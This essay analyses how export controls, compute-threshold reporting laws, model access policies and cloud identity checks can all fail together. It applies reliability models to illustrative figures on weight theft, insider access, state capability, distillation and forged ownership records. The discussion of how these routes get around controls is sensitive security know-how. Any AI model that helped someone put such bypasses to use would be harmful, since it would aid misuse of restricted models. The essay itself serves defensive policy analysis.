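# When one adversary capability defeats several supposedly independent AI controls at once

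## The three controls and the assumption that they fail separately

Governments and AI companies use several controls to keep the most capable AI systems away from people who would misuse them. Some laws place duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies restrict who may use the finished model. Cloud firms that rent out computing power may have to identify their customers. Supporters often describe these measures as layers, so that an attacker who gets through one should still meet another, but this works only if the layers fail for separate reasons.

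Suppose a foreign intelligence agency obtains a copy of a model that its American developer offers only to approved customers, perhaps through an employee or by breaking into the developer's network. The compute threshold no longer helps, because the model is already trained. The limit on who may use the model does not help either, because the developer enforces it on its own servers and the agency will run its copy elsewhere. The identity check at the cloud company matters only if the agency does not own enough machines and has to rent them.

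### Training, inference and weights

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished weights to answer requests. The usual unit of computation for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

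A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP, or roughly a month on ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so training takes as much computation as fifty billion answers. At two bytes each, the weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and one server with eight H100s can run them. Larger models need more machines to run, but training them still takes far more computation than answering with them, and someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of that computation.

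The amount of training is also a weaker guide than it once was to what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "inference gain" for the improvement from letting a model spend more computation on each question. Within limits, this makes up for less training. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with public weights, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also describe "asset gain", the improvement from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on software vulnerabilities. An intelligence agency might hold such data, so it could get more out of a stolen model than the developer's own testers did.

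### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous model without outside scrutiny. Regulators administer the threshold, but the developer counts the compute.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties in force since August 2025 |
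| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Report critical safety incidents; developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, safety test results and the protection of the weights to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |

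None of these laws forbids a developer to cross the threshold. In the EU, a model that crosses it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though the developer may contest this. The developer's added obligations are mostly paperwork, testing and security. On security, the EU Act requires developers to protect the model, SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights, and order 14110 made developers report on how they protected the model. A developer that understates its computation would therefore also escape scrutiny of its defences against theft.

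Understated compute figures would be hard to detect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures from developers. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

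### Inference access limits

An inference access limit is meant to keep a finished model from being used by the wrong people or for the wrong purposes. Whoever hosts the model enforces it. Sanctions law forbids serving some customers, but most other restrictions are company policy and can change at short notice.

The policies restrict access by location, ownership and purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, which leave out China and Russia. A country list does little to exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve. Usage policies prohibit purposes such as weapons development, and developers close accounts they link to crime. Developers also vet users before giving them access to some of the more capable models.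 In 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted to use certain models through its API for a government-issued identity document.

To apply these rules, a company needs to know where a user is, who owns the user's firm and what the user is doing with the model. It works this out from network addresses, payment details, documents and the requests themselves. A cloud provider would collect much the same information about its own customers, apart from the requests.

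The control also assumes that only the host has copies of the model, so it doesn't work once the developer has published the weights. Goemans and colleagues make the related point that guarding a proprietary model is most valuable while it is well ahead of public models, and extra computation at inference narrows that lead.

### Cloud identity checks

A cloud identity check, which cloud providers carry out, is meant to stop people from anonymously renting computing power that they could not buy or import. It is modeled on "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to find out who is behind an account.

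The broadest American version, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is still a proposed rule. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. It would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent of it. Providers could choose how to verify foreign customers' identities, but they would have to form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was.

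Providers would not have to verify Americans. A provider would therefore use unverified details to decide whether a customer needed verification, and the department asked the public whether those details would be enough. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to run the checks, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers would be exempt. Some commenters on an earlier notice expected the identity checks to fail because malicious actors know how to get around them.

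The second part of the draft would require providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later and said that it might include an amount of training computation. In that case, the cloud report would depend on a compute threshold, and a badly placed threshold would weaken both controls.

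The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked order 14110. The identity check rests on a different order, from January 2021, which the White House left in place when it renewed the underlying emergency in March 2025. In AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the identity check rule as proposed and not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but no final version appears to have followed.

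Narrower checks do have legal force. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective from 15 January 2026, lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, replacing a presumption of denial. The applicant must certify that the recipient will use rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It must also list remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in any of eight jurisdictions, including China, Iran and Russia. The data centre that receives the chips does the screening, so the American control depends on a Chinese operator knowing its customers and reporting them honestly. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have also needed a licence since November 2026 for chips bound for data centres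 that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Cloud providers' billing systems already record chip type, hours of use and power draw. These records can reveal a large training run without relying on what the customer says. But as Ansari notes, each provider has records only for its own machines, and none for hardware that a customer owns.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

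In engineering, defence in depth means stacking several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of the idea in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. In these fields, failure does serious damage, the systems are complex and nobody can list the threats in advance. Designers therefore want independent, redundant layers, so that safety never depends on a single one, however strong it looks.

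In the best-known picture of this idea, the psychologist James Reason compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes where it is weak. A second slice usually covers the holes in the first, and an accident gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. Reason distinguished the "active failure" that directly triggers an accident, such as an operator's mistake, from the "latent failures" already in the system. In public health, vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they prevent many infections, and the changes that let a virus escape a vaccine don't protect it from soap.

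AI policy has adopted both the idea of defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, describes defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of protection, but adds that layering is unlikely to be sufficient by itself. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explains that developers layer their safeguards because each technique has limitations, and with several in place a harmful event may still be preventable after one has failed. The update includes a Swiss cheese diagram. Company policy follows the same reasoning. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 called for a series of defensive layers around its more dangerous models, each intended to catch misuse that had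 passed the previous one.

The update is mainly about technical safeguards, such as filters that screen a model's answers. Extending the argument to laws, sales policies and identity checks needs separate evidence.

Stacking controls is appealing partly because the possible gain is so large. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with a stack of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion, which makes the stack far safer than the single technique. Without independence, that calculation doesn't apply, and the chance of all ten failing together could be anything up to one in ten.

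*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends that safety layers draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, because one corrupted sensor or false belief can otherwise defeat them all. For the three controls, the equivalent of a corrupted sensor might be a forged company register or a false figure from a developer.

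### Independent and common-cause failure

Two controls fail independently if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes two or more safeguards fail. Some engineers call this a "common-mode" failure.

Suppose a cloud provider discovers that it has been renting chips to a front company with forged ownership papers. If the developer of a restricted model accepts the same papers, it now has good reason to worry more about its own customers, because someone may have used one forgery to open accounts with both firms. The discovery gives the developer no such reason if the two firms check customers in unrelated ways and face unrelated attackers.

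Controls can also fail together without sharing any component. A well-funded intelligence service might bribe an employee at the developer and use forged papers at the cloud provider. The methods are unrelated, but both failures result from the service's resources, and an engineer who compared the controls component by component would miss this common cause. The Swiss cheese model is weakest here because the holes line up by chance in an accident, whereas an adversary looks for places where they line up and may be able to make new ones.

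Whether the three controls fail separately may depend on who is attacking. A fraudster with a stolen credit card may well find that the access limit and the identity check are separate obstacles, and is unlikely to be able to train a large model. The agency with the copied weights is in a very different position, and the same capability might let it defeat the compute threshold, the access limit and the identity check together.

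## The mathematics of safeguards that share a weakness

Reliability engineers have studied for decades how much protection several imperfect safeguards give when one cause can defeat them together. Their formulas apply to the three AI controls with little change if the common cause is an attacker instead of a power cut or a difficult input. Nobody has measured how often the AI controls fail, so the failure rates given for them here are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

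### The product rule

Suppose each of the three controls fails to stop one attacker in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Multiplying the controls' individual failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail assumes that they fail independently. In general, the chance that three controls all fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that both others have. If each control has a 10% failure rate, all three factors are 10% when the controls are independent. Without independence, the joint figure could be anything from zero to 10%, and testing each control separately doesn't narrow this range.

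Some of the trouble comes from using the word "independent" in different senses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that early writers on reliable software described "independent" teams building "independent" programs in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A regulator, an AI developer and a cloud provider are separate organisations with separate staff, but that alone doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

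### Beta factors and alpha factors

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. It splits each safeguard's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit every safeguard at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to one. For three safeguards:

P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^3

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.01 + 0.09^3, or about 1.07%. Each control fails 10% of the time, and nine-tenths of those failures are independent of the other controls, yet all three fail together roughly eleven times as often as the product rule predicts. The shared cause accounts for 93% of these joint failures.

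Adding a fourth control with the same weakness lowers the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas under the product rule it would fall tenfold. However many such controls a government adds, the risk stays above βQ, which is 1% here. Halving β instead lowers the risk with three controls to 0.59%. In practice, that might mean having the developer and the cloud provider check ownership against different records, so that one forged document no longer fools both.

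The model's weakness is that it treats shared causes as all-or-nothing. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual, states that when the common cause occurs, all the components in the group fail. Real causes often defeat only some of them. A forged passport might get someone past the identity check and the access limit without affecting whether a developer reports its training compute.

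The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed in 1987, allows for partial failures. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* (O'Connor and Mosleh) defines the factor α_k as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of the m components fail. For three controls, α_1 covers events that defeat one control, α_2 those that defeat two and α_3 those that defeat all three. The fractions add up to one. An analyst can estimate them by counting past events, as Ma, Atwood and Schroeder did with American nuclear plant data in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (2021).

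The split can matter a good deal. In this example, each control still fails 10% of the time, and shared causes still account for one percentage point of that. Of that point, 0.7 comes from causes that defeat exactly one other control as well, divided equally between the two possible partners, and 0.3 comes from causes that defeat all three. The chance that all three fail drops to about 0.47%, less than half the beta-factor result. Causes that defeat all three at once still account for most of this. The rest comes from combinations, such as a cause that defeats two controls while the third fails independently.

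Both models suit groups of similar machines. O'Connor and Mosleh list the models' limitations: they treat components as interchangeable, assume that any cause of failure can spread through the whole group, and use a ratio of shared to single failures taken from other systems. These limitations may be tolerable for three pumps of the same make. But a reporting law, a sales policy and an identity check are not interchangeable, and there is no comparable record of past failures for estimating the ratio.

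O'Connor and Mosleh therefore extend the model to track causes. In their example, two pumps share a maintenance team and a room, while another pair shares only an installation procedure, so a maintenance error can spread within the first pair but not the second. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a related way of building causes into the calculation. For AI controls, the equivalent would be to ask which controls each cause, such as a bribed employee or a forged company register, can affect.

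### Independent against each attacker, dependent overall

The beta and alpha models need an identifiable event that disables several safeguards at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that safeguards can fail together without such an event.

Eckhardt and Lee studied a scheme for critical software, such as flight control, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote among the results. For each possible input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs that might have been written that would get x wrong. Later writers call this the input's difficulty. The teams in the model do not influence each other, so their programs fail independently on any given input. But some inputs are harder than others, and they are harder for every team.

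Two coins tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions illustrate the effect. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is the average of 0.4^2 and 0.6^2, which is 26%, because the coins share the same condition on each toss, even though neither affects the other.

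Even a one-point gap can grow quickly when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. A majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but it takes seventeen programs when the inputs vary in difficulty.

The same reasoning applies to the controls, with attackers in place of inputs. Suppose, again for illustration, that 95% of attackers are ordinary and beat each of the three controls with probability 0.05, while the other 5% are highly capable and beat each with probability 0.95. Suppose too that the controls fail independently for any given attacker.

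Each control's overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Cubing that gives the product rule's prediction of 0.086%. The correct method is to work out the joint failure rate for each kind of attacker first and average afterwards:

0.95 × 0.05^3 + 0.05 × 0.95^3 ≈ 0.043

So all three controls fail against 4.3% of attackers, fifty times the prediction. Almost all of those attackers are highly capable ones.

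The defender's estimates change as an attacker of unknown capability gets past each control. Before the attack, the defender puts the chance that the first control fails at 9.5%. If it fails, the attacker is as likely to be highly capable as ordinary, because the two groups contribute equally to failures of a single control, so the second control has a 50% chance of failing. If the second also fails, the attacker is 95% likely to be highly capable, and the third has a 90.5% chance of failing. Multiplying 0.095, 0.5 and 0.905 again gives a 4.3% chance that all three fail.

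The general result for two controls is short. Write θ for an attacker's chance of beating either one. Against that attacker both fail with probability θ^2, and the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance:

P(both fail) = (average θ)^2 + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule's estimate, and the variance is the error in that estimate. A variance is never negative, so the product rule never overstates the risk in this model, and it is exact only if every attacker is equally able. In the example, the first term is 0.9% and the variance is 3.85%, so two controls fail together against 4.75% of attackers.

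With three controls the variance is no longer enough, because the average of θ^3 also depends on how lopsided the distribution is:

P(all three fail) = (average θ)^3 + 3 × (average θ) × variance + third central moment

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is large when a few attackers are far more able than the rest. The three terms come to 0.09%, 1.10% and 3.12%, so most of the joint risk comes from those few attackers. Someone who knew only the average and the variance would miss this.

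In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) measures this kind of error with a "dependency factor", which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. Bishop defines the factor for pairs. In the example, it is about 5 for two of the controls and 50 when extended to all three, so the error grows as controls are added.

A shared weakness also makes it less obvious what to improve. Suppose the defenders cut each control's failure rate against ordinary attackers from 5% to 1%. Each control's overall failure rate drops from 9.5% to 5.7%, which would look like good progress in any report on that control, but the joint failure rate stays at 4.3%. If they instead reduce highly capable attackers' success against each control from 95% to 50%, each control's overall rate drops only to 7.25%, but the joint rate falls to 0.64%.

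Some security specialists object to putting probabilities on deliberate acts. Littlewood and Strigini, who applied Eckhardt and Lee's model to intrusion detection systems, reply that the probabilities describe the defender's uncertainty. An attacker may know exactly what he is about to do, but the system's owner does not know who will attack next or how. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the probabilities can be very hard to estimate. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but they think extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The 5% in the example is also hard to estimate. Even so, the model shows that, over a wide range of values, stacking controls helps much less than the product rule suggests if attackers differ greatly in ability and the same ones are strong against every control.

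### Controls with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that what is hard for one program is equally hard for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams have to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For controls A and B, with average failure rates Q_A and Q_B, the result becomes:

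P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when attackers who are good at beating A also tend to be good at beating B. It is negative when those attackers tend to be bad at beating B, and then both controls fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all attackers forge documents and half hijack the accounts of approved customers. The forgers beat the identity check 19% of the time and the access limit 1% of the time. For the hijackers, these rates are reversed. Each control fails 10% of the time overall, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 1%. The actual rate is 0.19 × 0.01 for both groups, or 0.19%, about a fifth of that.

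A small share of highly capable attackers can remove almost all the benefit of the controls having different weaknesses. If one attacker in a hundred can beat each control with probability 0.95, the joint failure rate rises nearly sixfold, to 1.09%. The product rule would then give 1.18%, so the controls still fail together slightly less often than they would if they were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two design aims that people often confuse. One is to isolate the safeguards, with separate staff, premises and suppliers. At best this approaches independence, since any influence they still share tends to make them fail together. The other is to make each safeguard especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the rest. Only this second approach can produce negative covariance by design, and it requires the designers to know which attacks defeat which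 safeguard.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, for example, had found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Even so, if two methods are equally good on average, a pair built by different methods should outperform a pair built by the same one. If the methods are not equally good, a second control with very different weaknesses may be so poor in general that the pair performs worse than two copies of the better control.

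### Fault trees and the route around the controls

All of these formulas assume that an attacker has to get past every control. One way to check this assumption is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the harm and works backwards through the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

Whether an attacker must beat every control or just one can matter more than any correction for dependence. If three independent controls each fail 10% of the time, an attacker who must beat all three (an AND gate) succeeds 0.1% of the time. An attacker who needs to beat only one (an OR gate) succeeds 27% of the time. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes a motor controller with three encrypted channels. An attacker who wants to send the motor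 false commands must break two of the channels, so the third makes the system safer. An attacker who only wants to read the data can break any one of them, so each extra channel adds another way in. Spare copies of a model's weights add risk in the same way, because a thief needs only one.

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a combination that is no longer enough. Listing the minimal cut sets shows every distinct way a system can fail. Short ones deserve attention because few things have to go wrong.

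O'Connor and Mosleh analyze a cooling system with three pumps and two generators, using made-up data. Generator 1 powers pump 1, generator 2 powers pumps 2 and 3, and the system needs only one working pump. Without shared causes of failure, there are four minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that disable the system: both generators; pump 1 and generator 2; generator 1 and pumps 2 and 3; or all three pumps. They then add events for shared causes, one of which disables both generators and so forms a cut set by itself. The system's failure probability is 1.7 in 10,000, compared with about 0.5 in 10,000 if every component failed independently. The shared generator failure accounts for 72% of the total.

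For the AI controls, the basic tree has a single minimal cut set, which contains the failures of the threshold, the access limit and the identity check. A common cause adds a cut set with one member, as does a bypass, which is a route to the harm that avoids the controls. A common cause breaks the controls, whereas a bypass may leave them all working perfectly.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and so avoids all three controls. Without a theft, each control again fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. If the government halves every control's failure rate, their joint failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.0125%, but the total risk falls only to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of theft instead lowers the total risk to about 1.1%.

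Whether governments should spend on preventing theft before improving the controls depends on the attackers. The table repeats the calculation with the earlier mix of ordinary and highly capable attackers. In its last row, only the highly capable attackers can steal weights, and they succeed 40% of the time, which keeps the overall chance of theft at 2%. All figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Total risk at the start | After halving every control's failure rate | After halving the chance of theft |
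|---|---|---|---|
| Controls fail independently | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Mixed attackers, all equally likely to steal weights | 6.2% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Mixed attackers, only the highly capable steal weights | 4.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

In the first row, theft accounts for nearly all of the risk. In the other two, highly capable attackers usually get through the controls even without the theft, so making theft harder achieves little unless the controls also improve. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would miscalculate the total and might also recommend the wrong fix.

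The most important of the example's other assumptions is that the thief needs nothing besides the stolen model. If he has to rent machines from a cloud provider that checks identities, the cut set becomes the theft plus a failure of the identity check. With the numbers from the first row, the total risk drops from 2.1% to 0.3%, and the identity check becomes the most valuable of the three controls because it now appears in every cut set. For a state with its own data centres, the risk is still 2.1%. The example also assumes that the stolen model is capable enough to do the harm, that nobody notices the theft in time to respond, and that every other route must get past all three controls.

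Analysts who combine these methods have to avoid counting the same dependency twice. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says that common-cause events in a plant model represent dependencies whose mechanisms the fault tree does not already include explicitly. If the tree includes weight theft as its own event, weight theft should not also increase β.

### When the attacker chooses

A model of random faults weights each route to failure by its probability, but an attacker who knows the routes can choose the best one.

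A highly capable attacker from the last row of the table who has time for only one approach will go through the controls, which works 86% of the time, rather than steal the weights, which works 40% of the time. Halving the chance that theft succeeds therefore doesn't change his chance of success. If the defenders halve every control's failure rate instead, the chance of getting through all three falls to 11%, so he switches to theft. His chance of success falls from 86% to 40%, not to the 11% that someone looking only at the controls would report.

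Attackers can also try again. Suppose an ordinary criminal has a 10% chance of beating each control on any attempt. If he must beat all three in the same attempt, he needs a thousand attempts on average. If he can keep each success, for example by holding on to a verified account while he works on the next control, he needs an average of only thirty attempts, ten per control, even though the controls' failure rates are the same. The defender can prevent this by making the attacker start again after a failure, for instance by closing every account linked to the failed attempt.

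How much extra work a second or third safeguard creates also depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the thirteen root servers of the internet's naming system, which keep the service running as long as one survives. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces thirteen times the work. If he finds a flaw that opens a back door in all of them, breaking into the other twelve after the first takes almost no extra work. If a subtle corruption planted in one server can spread to the rest, he needs to break into only one. Gashi and colleagues similarly conclude that giving each channel its own encryption key can greatly increase an attacker's effort but will not make up for a serious flaw in the encryption itself.

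The product rule is the least reliable of the results above when an attacker can choose his method. Measured beta and alpha factors are not much more reliable, because they reflect only how often shared causes arose by accident. The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller still hold for any fixed mix of attackers and methods, but they cannot predict the effect of a repair, since attackers will change their methods in response. They also assume that the controls fail independently against any given attacker. If what he learns from beating one control helps him beat the next, the true joint risk is higher than the formulas give.

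Even if the controls are dependent, the chance that they all fail against a given attacker and method cannot exceed the chance that the strongest one fails. One control that reliably stops intelligence agencies is therefore worth more against them than three that usually don't, provided the agency cannot bypass it.

Cut sets also remain valid, because they describe what is sufficient for the harm and don't require probabilities. To draw them up for the three controls, an analyst works out, for each thing an attacker might have, which controls it defeats and what else the attacker would need.

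## Which capability defeats which control

An attacker who wants to misuse a restricted AI model might have a stolen copy of its weights, an accomplice on the developer's staff or the resources of a state. The attacker might also be able to distil the model on a large scale, which means training another model on its answers to a great many questions. The table shows how each capability alone affects the three controls.

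| Capability | Compute threshold | Inference access limit | Cloud identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Bypassed | Bypassed | Untouched if the holder must rent chips; bypassed if he owns enough |
| An insider at the developer | Weakened | Broken | Untouched, unless the developer is also the cloud provider |
| A capable state | Bypassed for models it trains at home | Weakened | Broken at home; weakened abroad |
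| Large-scale distillation | Bypassed | Weakened | Untouched |

A control is broken if it applies to the attacker but fails to stop him, and bypassed if he causes the harm without encountering it. A weakened control stops only some of the attempts it would otherwise have stopped. An untouched control works as well as it did before, though it may not have worked well. The entries are based on how each control works, not on measurements.

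Several controls can fail together because the model moves to a place where they do not apply, because they depend on the same record or the same firm, or because the attacker has authority over the people who run them. These causes need different fixes. Better account checks, for example, do not control access to a copy of the model that is already outside the developer's servers.

### When the model moves

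Anyone who holds a copy of the weights bypasses both the compute threshold and the access limit, as the intelligence agency does in the opening example. Nobody can recall or patch a stolen copy, and its holder can strip out or forge the data showing where it came from. Ansari makes the same points about models whose weights are public.

The thief still needs chips to run the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating cloud providers partly on the fact that leading models take a great deal of computing power to run at scale, as well as to train. How much the need for chips hinders a thief depends on what he wants to do with the model.

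The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips gives a sense of how much computing power is involved. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

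Training the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would take about thirteen months on 760 H100s, compared with one month on ten thousand. Running a stolen copy is much easier. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, the 760 chips could produce more than thirty million answers a day, each a thousand tokens long. If each task instead took ten million tokens, as hours of work by an AI agent might, the chips would complete about three thousand a day, or about three hundred with a model ten times larger.

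The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model but a much smaller obstacle to misusing a stolen one. It would probably constrain a company trying to build a large business on the stolen weights, but a group planning a single attack may never come near it. The rule also adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. This too affects training more, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data, whereas a single server can produce a whole answer.

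The rule applies only to companies tied to the listed countries. A thief from anywhere else who rents machines faces only his cloud provider's identity check, which in the United States is still a proposal. The check identifies the customer but reveals little about what he runs. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring the content of work on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. They also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. The theft doesn't weaken the identity check, but a thief with valid identity documents, or a helper who has them, may pass it.

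The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the government never enforced. American export controls now cover advanced chips but have no separate category for model weights.

Distillation also moves some of a model's abilities out of reach of the controls. The student model, which learns from the original's answers, can take far less computation to train than the original did. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a "teacher" above the compute threshold, never deploys it, and uses it to produce a marketable student below the threshold. This is even simpler for an outsider who distils another company's model, because that company has already done the expensive training and reported it.

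The access limit still gives some protection against distillation. A distiller needs a very large number of answers, so he runs into the limit repeatedly, and the host may notice the pattern and close his accounts. Developers have reported campaigns of this kind. The host can't control the answers he has already collected or any student model he trains on them. But unlike a thief who steals the weights, he gets only the abilities he manages to copy, and the rest stay behind the access limit.

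The distiller also has to train and run the student somewhere, so the identity check remains. But the student may be small, so a control with a computing-power threshold, such as the November rule, is less likely to affect the distiller than a check on every customer.

### When controls share a record or a firm

Several of the rules, like Anthropic's majority-ownership rule, depend on who owns a company. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the American export control bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country, wherever the buyer is located (summarised in Baker McKenzie, *BIS clarifies license requirements for advanced computing items*, 2026). The November rule applies the same test to the customers of data centres.

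One false ownership record could therefore get a company access to a restricted model, a shipment of chips and rented computing power. The November rule is especially vulnerable to this. Its licence requirement applies if a party has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. So an exporter who reasonably believes a forged company register may not realise that he needs a licence.

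When ownership records are accurate, differences between the rules provide some protection. A company openly 40 percent owned by a Chinese firm would not fall under Anthropic's majority rule, but the draft American identity check would require a cloud provider to identify that owner. This protection disappears if the company uses the same document to hide the owner from everyone who checks.

An insider at a developer can defeat the access limit for individual customers but can only weaken the training-compute threshold. An employee who manages accounts can approve a customer whom the company should refuse, or exempt that customer from monitoring. An employee who prepares reports for a regulator might understate the training compute, since regulators rely on the developer's figures. But a large training run involves many colleagues and produces large bills, so one person would struggle to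 hide it for long.

Working for the developer doesn't help an employee pass the cloud identity check, because a separate cloud company decides which customers to accept. If he copies the weights, he also gains the capability in the first row of the table, but he still has to pass the check to rent chips.

This separation is weaker when the two companies are closely connected. Some leading developers, such as Google, run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues also point to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They argue that a company should not escape oversight by calling its use of computing power internal or failing to list itself as a customer.

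Heim and colleagues also want cloud providers to do much more than check identities. They describe four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers and their use of computing power.
- As a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

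In one example, a developer claims to be training several small models rather than one large one. The provider checks this claim against its own records of the work and reports any mismatch. The provider could also refuse to supply the chips for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It can use its billing records for this.

The compute threshold and the identity check would then depend on the same records. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer understates its compute 10% of the time and that, independently, a provider's records are false 5% of the time. Whenever the records are false, the provider's identity check fails. If the provider doesn't check the developer's figures, the threshold fails 10% of the time, and both controls fail together 0.5% of the time. If the provider does check them, the threshold fails only when the figures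 and the records are both false, which is 0.5% of the time. The identity check also fails in all of those cases, so both controls still fail together 0.5% of the time.

The extra check has made the threshold twenty times more reliable but has not made the pair any harder to defeat. It is still worth having if an unreported training run is dangerous in itself, but it does not help against an attacker who has already corrupted the provider's records.

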